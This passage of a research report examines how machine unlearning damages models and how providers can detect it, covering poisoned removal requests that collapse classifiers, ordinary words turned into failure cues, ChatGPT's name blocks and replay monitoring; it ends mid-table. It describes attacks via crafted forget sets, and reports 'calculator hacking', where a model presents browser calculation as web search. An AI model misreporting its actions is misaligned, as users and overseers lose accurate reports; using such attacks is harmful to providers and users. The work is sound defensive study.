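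The test has to be sensitive enough to detect a small loss. Wuerkaixi and colleagues built TRAVIS, a set of more than 150 texts per model, for this purpose. They had the model generate sentences, kept the ones it had probably seen in training, and tested whether the changed model could complete each one from its first 70%. To check the test's sensitivity, they added random noise to the weights. The TRAVIS score fell from 0.764 to 0.758 at a noise level of 0.5%, while scores on TOFU and Harry Potter text didn't change until the noise reached 2%, if at all. Random noise affects all the weights, but unlearning damage is often concentrated, so a provider would also need questions on topics close to each removed subject.

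The comparison with joint removal also suggests a cheaper precaution. A provider could collect requests for a few weeks, then unlearn them together with all earlier ones, starting each time from the original model. The provider would have to keep the original weights and everything people had asked it to delete, which may defeat the purpose of a privacy request.

### Requests that damage the model

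Most unlearning research assumes that the forget set came from the training data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when it didn't. They made barely visible changes to training images from two classifiers, then submitted the altered images for removal by gradient ascent. Accuracy on new images fell to as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and 0.4% on ImageNet. Forget sets of 10 to 100 images were enough, and including a retained set in the unlearning procedure didn't prevent the collapse.

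Any general test would reveal this, so a provider's first defence is to test the model after every request and before serving it. Huang and colleagues also made requests aimed at a single CIFAR-10 class, which severely cut accuracy on that class while keeping the drop on the other classes below 10%. The overall score would fall only moderately, which could be mistaken for the normal effect of unlearning, so the provider needs a score for each class.

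Screening the requests turned out to be difficult. A provider that can't store its training images might keep short fingerprints of them and reject any request that is too far from every fingerprint. But honest users may send recompressed copies, so the check has to allow small differences. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of fingerprint and a comparison of embeddings, using the AUC to measure how well each separated harmful images from honest copies. When the harmful images could be altered without limit, the AUC was usually above 0.7. When the alterations were small, it often fell well below 0.5, meaning the harmful images were closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so any threshold strict enough to stop them would reject most honest users first.

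Storing the full images and comparing pixels didn't solve this either. It helped to use the submitted image only to look up the closest stored one and then unlearn the stored image, so that the altered version never enters the procedure. But some selections of genuine images can still do harm. Unlearning an unfavourable selection of ten CIFAR-10 images produced an error of 30.9% on the retained set, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection. Huang and colleagues found such cases by drawing 3,000 selections at random, so an honest group of requests could occasionally have the same effect.

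These experiments cover only image classifiers and methods based on gradient ascent. Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low because few services had deployed unlearning.

### Ordinary words that make a model fail

Damage to a language model can be much harder to see. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness that *RA²* also tests for. The removed material acts as a cue for the model to pretend ignorance, so the model also fails on unrelated questions in the same prompt. Because unlearning doesn't distinguish the words that carry the unwanted knowledge from the ordinary words around them, a common word that appears unusually often in the forget set can become a cue too. The model then fails when a user writes that word in an unrelated prompt.

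Ren and colleagues reworded about a third of the entries in a forget set so that "please" or "then" appeared more often. The added words made up about 2% of the text in the TOFU experiments. They then unlearned the reworded set from Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) using gradient difference, NPO, and training to answer "I don't know". The table shows the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced after unlearning 10% of TOFU, averaged over retained authors, real authors and world facts. The last column shows results with the remedy described below.

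| Model and method | Normal questions, honest request | Normal questions, harmful request | Questions with the word, honest request | Questions with the word, harmful request | Same, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.702 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.734 | 0.765 | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 |
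| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.426 | 0.378 | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.499 | 0.515 | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 |

In five of the six rows, the score on normal questions was slightly higher after the harmful request than after the honest one, so a provider that relied on a standard benchmark would have seen nothing wrong. An average over real prompts might also miss the damage. If 10% of prompts contained the word, the overall score in the first row would be 0.700 after the honest request and 0.693 after the harmful one.

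The effect varied from run to run. For gradient difference on Llama, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.188, larger than the mean of 0.160. The effect was also weaker on RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities. On that benchmark, the harmful request lowered Llama's scores on questions containing the word by 31% for gradient difference and 15% for NPO, and Mistral's by 51% and 27%.

Stopping early wouldn't have protected the model, because the forget set and the common word both became cues between steps 10 and 20. In Ko and colleagues' run, by contrast, most of the damage to adjacent questions came near the end.

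### Screening text and limiting what the model forgets

Ren and colleagues tested two existing defences, averaging the scores over the three methods. The first removes the entries that the model predicts worst before unlearning, on the theory that manipulated text looks unusual. It didn't work well because the rewording was too natural, and scores on questions with the word reached only 0.336 on Llama and 0.181 on Mistral. The second keeps training the unlearned model on clean data. On Llama this raised the score to 0.537, but the score on the forget set also rose to 0.343, so part of the removed material had come back. Ko and colleagues' repairs had the same drawback.

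Ren and colleagues' own remedy, scope-aware unlearning, adds a term to the objective:

L_u + η · L(y | x_f ⊕ x)

L_u is the normal unlearning objective, and x_f ⊕ x is a forget-set prompt joined to a retained-set prompt x. L is the ordinary training error for producing y, the correct answer to x, and η sets the strength of the term, which trains the model to answer normal questions while the cue is present. This requires no new data and no guess about which words are dangerous.

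On Llama with 10% of TOFU removed, the remedy brought scores on questions with the word back to at least the level of an honest request. With 5% removed, it recovered most of the loss, but scores stayed below that level for all three methods (0.558 against 0.662 for gradient difference). On Mistral, it recovered only part of the loss, and it lowered the score on normal questions for five of the six combinations of method and forget-set size. With NPO and 10% removal, for example, that score fell from 0.584 to 0.438. The remedy can also weaken the removal. For gradient difference on Llama, it raised the score on the forget set from 0.008 to 0.199. A provider would therefore have to test the remedy on its own model before relying on it.

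*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) tries to avoid the problem earlier by unlearning only the words that carry information specific to the forget set. The method preserved more of the model's general ability on two benchmarks, but it needs two extra models during unlearning, and the researchers didn't have the resources to try it on larger models. Huang and colleagues' lookup might also help when the submitted text is a reworded version of something in the training data, because unlearning the stored original leaves out the added words. It wouldn't work for a request that describes facts about a person in the requester's own words, since there may be no single original to retrieve.

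To catch this kind of damage, a provider should log failures by the words that prompts contain. It can prepare by listing the common words that appear much more often in each forget set than in ordinary text, then asking the original and unlearned models the same questions with and without each word. If adding "please", for example, lowers the unlearned model's score much more than the original's, the word has become a cue. Comparing live requests that contain the word with those that don't is less reliable, because people who write "please" may also ask different questions.

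This damage can also be accidental. For example, if a law firm asks for the removal of thousands of letters that begin with the same polite phrase, the phrase may become a cue. Ren and colleagues tested only deliberate rewording, so how often accidental damage would occur is unknown.

### The model that users receive

A provider can test a model and then serve it with slight changes, such as lower numerical precision to save memory, a system prompt before each conversation or different input processing. Even with identical weights, a model can behave differently if other stored numbers have changed.

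Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, studied one such set of numbers in image classifiers. Many of these models contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using a stored average and a stored spread for each channel (one of the streams of activations within a layer):

output = (activation − stored average) / stored standard deviation

A model's normalisation state is the set of stored averages and standard deviations it uses to rescale activations. Training calculates these values from the data passing through the model and doesn't adjust them directly, as it does the weights. Unlearning can therefore change the weights and leave the state out of date. Suppose a channel used to average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and unlearning shifts its average to 6. An activation of 6 should now be rescaled to 0, but the old state rescales it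 to 1, so later layers receive a shifted signal.

Shen and Li collected released checkpoints and confirmed that 263 of them reproduced their published accuracy. They then kept every weight identical, recalculated the normalisation state from retained data, and measured accuracy again. They repeated this ten times with different samples on 221 checkpoints, and counted a checkpoint as changed only if its accuracy rose by more than 1.2 percentage points all ten times. A checkpoint whose true gain was exactly 1.2 points would meet this criterion by chance about once in 1,000 times.

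By this strict rule, accuracy changed on the forget set for 47 checkpoints, on the retained set for 39 and on test pictures for 40. The median change among the 47 was about 2.2 points. One unlearning method showed no meaningful change on average, but 8 of its 45 checkpoints moved past the margin, so testing the method can't replace testing the particular model. The cause seemed to be outdated statistics rather than surviving traces of the deleted pictures, because including deleted pictures in the sample used for recalculation moved forget accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

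Recalculation changed few conclusions. Under one benchmark, an unlearned model passes if its accuracy on the forget set is within 5 points of its accuracy on test images. For one checkpoint the gap was 4.14 points as released and 5.73 after recalculation, so it went from pass to fail. Across both releases, 12 such verdicts changed, but only four of these involved a larger shift than recalculation causes in models that had unlearned nothing. Of another 45 models that Shen and Li trained themselves, 20 moved past the margin set for that group, but no verdict changed.

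The effect can be much larger. In pairs of self-trained models with identical weights, where only one had updated its state during unlearning, test accuracy differed by 9.5 to 75.8 points. The measuring procedure had a similar problem. Shen and Li first processed the images differently from how the original developers had during training, which roughly doubled the largest average change for any method, from 2.47 to 5.02 points.

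None of this applies directly to language models, whose normalisation layers store no running statistics. But any model may be quantised, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Shen and Li tested static quantisation, which fixes the range of the activations in advance from sample data, on 118 image checkpoints, including 47 transformers. None moved past the margin. They tried only one setting, and the result doesn't show how quantisation would affect language models.

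*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) provides evidence that quantisation can make an unlearned model recall what it was trained to forget. Rounding is a plausible reason. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418 and the quantised model can store only multiples of 0.05, both values become 0.40 and the change disappears. Some collateral damage could disappear in the same way, while rounding elsewhere could make other damage worse. Users of the full-precision and quantised versions might then report different problems, even though both versions have the same name.

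A provider should rerun its tests on the unlearned model exactly as served, and on the original model after the same deployment steps. Suppose the original scores 80 in the laboratory and 78 when quantised, while the unlearned model scores 79 and 74. Unlearning then lowers the score by 1 point in the laboratory and by 4 points when quantised. Comparing the quantised unlearned model with the laboratory original would show a drop of 6 points, of which 2 come from quantisation alone.

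The log for each test should record the weights, the numerical precision, the system prompt, any filters and, if the model has one, the normalisation state. Shen and Li recommend that developers publish how they calculated that state next to each result. They examined 19 unlearning papers that used such models and compared them with retraining, and only four mentioned it. They also found no quick way to predict which checkpoints' results would change, but all ten recalculations take less than 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

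The system prompt should be tested separately because it accompanies every request. If it contains "please" and a harmful forget set has turned that word into a cue, every conversation could be affected. Ren and colleagues put such words only in users' questions, so the effect of including them in a system prompt is untested. A laboratory test that omits the system prompt could not detect any such effect.

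## Damage that users found in released systems

Users of released products have sometimes found lost abilities that the provider had missed or left unfixed. The two best-documented cases are Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that became worse at drawing people, and ChatGPT, which in late 2024 could not write certain people's names. Neither is known to involve unlearning in the weights. Stability AI filtered Stable Diffusion's images before training, and OpenAI appears to have put an output filter on ChatGPT. But in both cases, the company's deliberate removal of something caused an unintended loss, which members of the public reported.

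### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the missing people

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that generates pictures from text, on 24 November 2022, according to a copy of the release notes on GitLink, a code-hosting site. The company had filtered adult content out of the training pictures. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not contain both children and adult content, according to The Decoder's article *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

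The filter relied on a detector from LAION, the group that assembled the pictures. The detector estimates the probability that a picture is unsafe, and the developer discards pictures that score above a chosen threshold. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, adapted from the developers' documentation, gives the threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1 and calls it conservative. The filter could therefore discard a picture even if the detector rated it as probably safe.

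As a hypothetical example, suppose a collection has 10 million pictures of people, 100,000 of them explicit, and the detector scores 30% of the harmless ones above 0.1. A filter that discards everything above 0.1 would then remove about 2.97 million harmless pictures to get rid of at most 100,000 explicit ones. It would keep nearly all pictures of mountains and kitchens, because they rarely look like adult content.

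Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported that the company's training-data filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get similar pictures of people. It also reported that architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. The damage seems to have fallen on the harmless material most like what the company had removed, as it did in most of the studies of distance.

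Complaints appeared within days on Reddit and on Discord, the chat service where Stability AI had its user community. Creative Bloq, a design magazine, quoted a Reddit user who wrote that the company had "nerfed the model", and reported that others were making pictures with the old and new versions to compare them. Users could make this comparison only because anyone could still run the old weights. Mostaque replied to critics on Discord himself, so the company learned of the problem in its own user community.

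### A repair in thirteen days

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, thirteen days after 2.0. For the smaller of the two main models, it continued training from the 2.0 weights for 220,000 steps with the threshold raised to 0.98, so that the filter excluded only pictures the detector was almost sure about. That is about a sixth of the 1.4 million steps used to train version 2.0, which is consistent with Mostaque's earlier statement that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it.

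Stability AI was open about the cause. It said that it had listened to users and that the new filter still removed adult content while making fewer false detections. The announcement included sample pictures but no measurements to support this. A higher threshold must also let some explicit pictures through, and the company did not say how many.

Version 2.1 comes closest to a controlled test of the filter because it kept the architecture of 2.0. But the extra training steps could have improved pictures of people even with the threshold still at 0.1. Separating the effect of the extra training from that of the new threshold would require a third model, trained for the same 220,000 steps at the old threshold.

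The model card for 2.1 gives little evidence of whether the repair worked. The developers compared versions on 10,000 random captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their overall result doesn't separate captions about people from those about trains or bowls of fruit. The card also still warns that faces and people may not come out properly, but that warning probably comes from the version 1 card, on which the text is based.

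### Lost artists and a second possible cause

Users also complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 no longer imitated Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator who had publicly objected to such copying. In earlier versions, adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt produced pictures that resembled his work. Many users concluded that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data.

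Mostaque denied this and blamed a change of text encoder, the component that converts the written description into numbers that steer the picture. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's encoder, CLIP, with LAION's OpenCLIP. If an encoder has seen few captions that name an artist, the name gives the image model almost no information, even if the artist's pictures are in the model's own training data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not", Mostaque wrote.

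Simon Willison, an independent software developer, gave the same explanation at the time in *29th November 2022*. Meyer (2022), in the Fortune newsletter *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, repeated the encoder explanation but noted that Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss whether fear of lawsuits had played a part. Artnet News described the change as removing the ability to name an artist in a prompt, which sounds more deliberate.

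The encoder explanation is probably right, since a new encoder would also explain why the model got worse at depicting celebrities. Outsiders could not fully check it, because only OpenAI knew what data its encoder was trained on. The explanation also leaves the motive open, since a company can choose an encoder partly because it was trained on less material about living artists.

The release therefore caused two losses that seem to have had different causes, and users who blamed censorship for both were right about at most one. Some of the apparent loss went away without any repair to the model. Stability AI reported that people got much better pictures within a few days of the release as they learned new ways to write prompts, such as listing what the picture should not contain. Complaints can therefore drop because users have found a workaround or stopped using the model.

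### ChatGPT and the name David Mayer

On 26 November 2024, someone asked on Reddit why ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Many others tried it over the following weekend, and ChatGPT would begin an answer, delete it, display "I'm unable to produce a response" and end the chat. A reporter then tried other names, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same failure for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. By 3 December, the names known to cause it also included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, David Faber, a television journalist, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer.

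Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or on its testing site, which suggests that the block was in the ChatGPT product and not in the model's weights. 404 Media found that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards also ended the chat. That prompt doesn't contain the name David Mayer, so a filter on users' input alone would have missed it. A filter on the output explains both results.

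The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reports that ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", the banking family member whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild. This suggests that a filter was simply matching the string "David Mayer".

The collateral damage affected other people with these names and anyone who needed to mention them. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture containing the name in barely legible letters could end another person's chat. The name worked much like the everyday words that Ren and colleagues turned into cues, since one harmless string made unrelated requests fail.

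### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI first said in general terms that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". By Tuesday 3 December, a week after the Reddit post, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. Nobody outside the company knows how long the block had existed before the post.

OpenAI admitted an error only for this name. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still ended the chat after the fix. A spokesman told the press that the company did not comment on individual cases.

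Zittrain told The New York Times that he had noticed the fault with his name a while earlier and didn't know the reason (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). Turley wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024) that searches for his name had failed for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Ars Technica had run into the block on Hood's name in mid-2023, while covering his dispute with OpenAI.

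### The link to erasure requests

Press accounts disagree about whether these blocks came from people asking OpenAI to erase their data. Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"* reported that the fault was unrelated to data-protection law or personal requests. The New York Times wrote that a tool had wrongly flagged the name "for privacy protection". Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI's ChatGPT crash at the name "David Mayer"?* quotes a TechCrunch reporter who thought each of the other people might have asked for some restriction. OpenAI's quoted statements neither confirm nor rule out a request, so Neowin's claim goes beyond the evidence.

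The known facts about each name don't point to a single rule:

| Name | Known dispute with OpenAI | Known request for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery; he threatened to sue | OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements |
| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim; he did not sue | None reported |
| Guido Scorza | None reported | Wrote publicly in 2023 about using EU law to delete his data |
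| Jonathan Zittrain | None reported | Says he never asked |
| David Faber | None reported | None reported |
| David Mayer | None reported | Unknown; de Rothschild denies asking |

The name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Testers also ruled out a connection with the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, because the names of other writers cited in it caused no errors.

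Journalists disputed the cause. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting a guess about the reason as fact. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that the filter originated with the Hood settlement in April 2023 and exists to stop ChatGPT inventing things about people. Ars Technica's tests are strong evidence of where the block was, but they cannot show why OpenAI listed each person. Techdirt inferred that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response to his deletion request, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

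OpenAI had a technical reason to prefer blocking. In a 2024 case over a wrong date of birth, it told the privacy group Noyb that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts, according to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) classes such filters as surface-level measures. The simplest ones match only the exact full name of a person who has asked for erasure, while better ones also recognise other references to that person. Exact matching affects everyone with the same name and misses phrases like "the mayor who reported the bribes". A broader filter would catch that phrase but would probably withhold more harmless text.

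### Removal requests in 2026

OpenAI now publishes a procedure, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. In the June 2026 version, anyone can make a request, with or without an account, if they consider information about them inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They must send proof of identity, the details that appear, links to the chats in which they appeared, and reasons for the request. OpenAI then weighs privacy against free expression and the public interest, considering factors such as the person's public role, the age and sensitivity of the information, and whether the person was a child at the time. It judges accuracy from the evidence it receives because it cannot investigate disputed facts itself. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data-protection authority.

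This procedure is more orderly than what Turley described. But OpenAI doesn't explain there whether it removes information with a filter or by changing the model, or whether it tests what else stops working. Other people named David Mayer can ask OpenAI to remove information, but the procedure gives them no way to ask for something to be restored.

### Reports from 2025

On 25 April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as online censorship, asked ChatGPT "Who is Jonathan Turley?" several times and got the old error message. ChatGPT readily answered the same kind of question about Nina Jankowicz, a former US disinformation official. The group's reading of the motive deserves caution, but the test was simple enough for anyone to repeat. By this test, Turley's name was still blocked nearly five months after the press coverage, whereas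 David Mayer's was repaired in a week.

The cartoonist Ted Rall wrote in *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* that ChatGPT returned the same error for his name and that OpenAI did not answer his emails. He suspected, without giving evidence, that he was being punished for a 2023 newspaper article in which he complained that ChatGPT had libelled him. A reader who tried the name in April 2025 also got the error, although ChatGPT then described Rall when asked about the reader. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two people. Rall's name was not on the lists from December 2024, either because OpenAI blocked it later or because nobody had tried it.

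Heise describes another 2025 case, in which Noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT had falsely described a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a murderer. ChatGPT no longer produced the story, but Noyb attributed this to the product's new ability to search the web and suspected that the model still falsely linked Holmen to murder. Outsiders have trouble confirming such a repair because a user who sees a correct answer can't tell which part of the system produced it.

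### How far user reports can be trusted

User reports work well for failures that are obvious and affect many people. Anyone can recognise deformed hands or a chat that suddenly ends. Both cases also spread because anyone could reproduce the fault in seconds, so others tested it themselves.

Rare topics are different. The expected number of reports per day is roughly

N × s × f × r

where N is the number of requests, s the share that concern the topic, f the share of those that fail, and r the chance that a user who gets a bad answer reports it. With ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 resembling Ko and colleagues' biology questions, the first three factors come to about 46 bad answers a day, as before. If one affected user in 1,000 complains, the provider receives about one report every three weeks, and each one will look like an isolated mistake. The reporting rate here is a guess,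 but even a rate ten times higher would yield only one report every two days.

How often users report a failure also depends on what kind it is. Users who get an error message know that something went wrong, but someone who gets a plausible, incorrect drug dose doesn't know to report it. Complaints will therefore overrepresent refusals, gibberish and missing features, and underrepresent the errors that could do the most harm. Users also can't see the total number of failures, so fifty angry posts could come from fifty failures or from five million.

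User reports are least reliable about causes. People on Reddit linked the David Mayer block to the Rothschild family, and 404 Media counted five threads about it on a forum for conspiracy theories. Some users asked ChatGPT for the cause. Its reply to The Independent's reporter listed privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets as possible causes, and its reply to the New York Times expressed uncertainty. Nothing indicates that the model had access to a record of the filter's decisions, so neither reply is evidence of the cause.

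User complaints also cover both intended and unintended losses. Many critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 wanted adult content back, which Stability AI had removed on purpose. Others only wanted better pictures of people.

A user's report is much more useful if it includes the exact prompt, the answer, the date and the product version, along with a similar prompt that works. If "David Mayer" fails and "David de Rothschild" works, for example, an engineer knows to look for a string match. The provider can also run the prompt through the earlier model, which users of a hosted product normally can't do. Without that comparison, a complaint about an unlearned model can show that an answer is bad, but not that the earlier model gave a good one.

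### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects reports about failures of AI systems, including press articles. Anyone can submit a report through a form, and the site has a submission queue and a guide for editors. It groups reports about the same events under a numbered incident and keeps each article's text, outlet and source link. One article can belong to several incidents. For example, the Ars Technica report on blocked names appears under Incident 855, which covers the blocks, and Incident 506, which covers the false harassment claim about Turley.

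The AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* is based on three reports, from Ars Technica, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The entry preserves their original wording, which makes it a good index to the evidence, but relying on press reports also makes the database depend on what journalists notice. They covered the blocked names after the Reddit thread spread, by which time Turley's name had been failing for over a year. A subtle loss of knowledge about vaccine storage would probably never get an article, and so might never be recorded as an incident.

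The database's summaries need checking against the underlying reports. The title of Incident 855 refers to names linked to defamation lawsuits, but Turley never sued, and no dispute with Zittrain or Faber is on record. The description attributes the errors to filters that block prompts containing the names, but the backwards-name test suggests that the filter checked the output. It also calls the cause "likely related to post-training interventions", which a reader could take to mean a change in the weights. Someone searching the database for collateral damage from removals would do better to look for symptoms, such as missing names or sudden refusals, than to rely on the stated causes.

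## Monitoring by the provider on live traffic

A provider can look for damage without waiting for complaints, because it also receives requests from people who never complain. While it keeps the old weights, it can run the same past requests through the old and unlearned models, or release the unlearned model to a few users and compare them with those still on the old one. No provider seems to have published results from doing this after unlearning, so the evidence below comes from ordinary model updates and from faults in the software that runs the models.

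### Replaying past conversations

In a replay, the provider runs the changed model on requests that users have already sent, and nobody outside the company sees the new answers. In a shadow deployment, the provider runs the model on requests as they arrive and logs its answers without serving them (*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, 2026). Because the requests come from users, they may cover topics that no examiner thought to test. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives some idea of the benefit. In its experiments on upgrades to software for embodied agents such as robots, shadow runs caught 17 cases of drift from policy and 8 of unstable retrying per repetition that isolated tests had missed.

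OpenAI has published the largest test of replay on a chat product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searched the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or invented tool results. After release, the researchers ran the same count on real traffic to check how well the replayed answers had predicted it. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

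For categories of disallowed content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

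Replay did less well against the simple guess that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that guess in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was closer in 8. Replay therefore seems most useful for large changes. This is encouraging for unlearning, because a damaged topic can go from almost no failures to many. But the 20 categories are kinds of misbehaviour, and none measures lost knowledge directly. Williams and colleagues also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the outcomes, and corrected two errors afterwards.

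The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rate, so any gap must come from the replay set-up. Most of the large errors came from the set-up. With a perfect one, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

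A provider that checks an unlearned model by replaying logged requests should also replay them through the original model, using the same set-up. If it compared the unlearned model's replayed answers with the original model's logged answers, it would blame unlearning for any faults in the replay.

Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. If the product can search the web, a search result may supply a fact the weights have lost, so a replay without a working search tool would overstate the damage users experience. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge shown a real and an imitated session mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past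 tool results and read-only network services.

An audit of live traffic can still miss failures on rare topics. Williams and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.4 sampled about 700,000 conversations. They calculated that it would probably detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of answers, assuming it catches everything that appears ten times. A topic that makes up one request in 100,000 would appear about seven times in that sample, so the audit could miss the damage even if the unlearned model failed every time. Importance sampling could cover more of the topics near the removed subject, and Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for rare failures.

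The sample was also limited to ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded temporary chats, business customers, the API and any conversation with an attached file, so it would miss a laboratory technician's question about an uploaded protocol. Each replay ends after one answer, so it can't show whether the user would have got a correct answer by asking again.

### Staged release with a comparison group

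In a staged release, the provider gives the unlearned model to a small, randomly chosen group of users, often called a canary, while the rest keep the original. For prompt changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching for 24–48 hours, and rolling back immediately if users become less satisfied or answers pass fewer checks.

The provider should run the unlearned and original models at the same time, because failure rates change from week to week even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, partly because the system prompt changed. A provider that compared this week's unlearned model with last week's original could easily mistake such variation for damage, or miss real damage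 hidden by it.

A simultaneous comparison is also limited because, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, the requests may be shifting while it runs. For example, a trial during the school holidays will contain few homework questions, so it provides little evidence of how the model will handle them in term time.

It makes sense to assign users and not single requests, since someone who gets a bad answer often tries again. If the second attempt went to the other model, the provider would see a failure followed by a success and couldn't tell how the unlearned model handles a retry. The provider can then compare several signals, topic by topic:

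- **Refusals** are easy to count automatically. Some are intended, so the provider has to count those about the removed subject separately.
- **Retries** happen when a user regenerates an answer or rewords the question. People also do this for variety, so only the difference between the groups is informative.
- **Negative ratings** show that a user was unhappy, but like complaints they are rare and miss errors that users don't notice.
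- **Grades from another model** can reveal fluent wrong answers, provided that the grader knows the right one. The original model's answer to the same request can serve as a guide.

A user's tone can also help reveal damage. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. The model described a different earthquake from outdated sources and kept giving the same answer while the user repeatedly questioned it. The same method might reveal that unlearning had removed a fact, if the user happened to know it.

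To track a model over a longer period, *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of answers for each type of request and measuring how much it changes. One measure of this change is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Suppose the original model answers 95% of questions about vaccine storage, refuses 3% and writes gibberish for 2%, while the unlearned model answers 60%, refuses 38% and writes gibberish for 2%. The distance is (35 + 35 + 0) / 2 = 35 percentage points.

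The provider can measure this distance from the previous version or from the first one. The choice matters when the provider unlearns repeatedly. If ten removals each raise the refusal rate by two percentage points, any one change looks minor, but the last version's refusal rate is 20 points higher than the first's.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose that a topic makes up 0.1% of conversations, and unlearning raises its failure rate from 2% to 40% while every other topic stays at 2%. The overall failure rate then becomes

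0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 40% = 2.038%

which is barely higher than the original 2.000%. A standard approximation for the number of conversations needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates of the original and the unlearned model. The value 1.96 accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For the overall rates, n is about 2.1 million. Within the topic it is only about 14, and it takes about 14,000 conversations of all kinds to collect that many.

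A provider that checks 1,000 topics has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than the procedure Pope and colleagues used, raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.06 and the requirement to 43 conversations on the topic, or 43,000 in all.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of poorer measurements. In the first, the damaged topic is a tenth of a wider group, such as all of microbiology. In the second, the only signal is a negative rating, which users give to one bad answer in 50.

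| What the provider compares | Failure rate or rating rate, before → after | Conversations needed in that slice, per group | Conversations of all kinds, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
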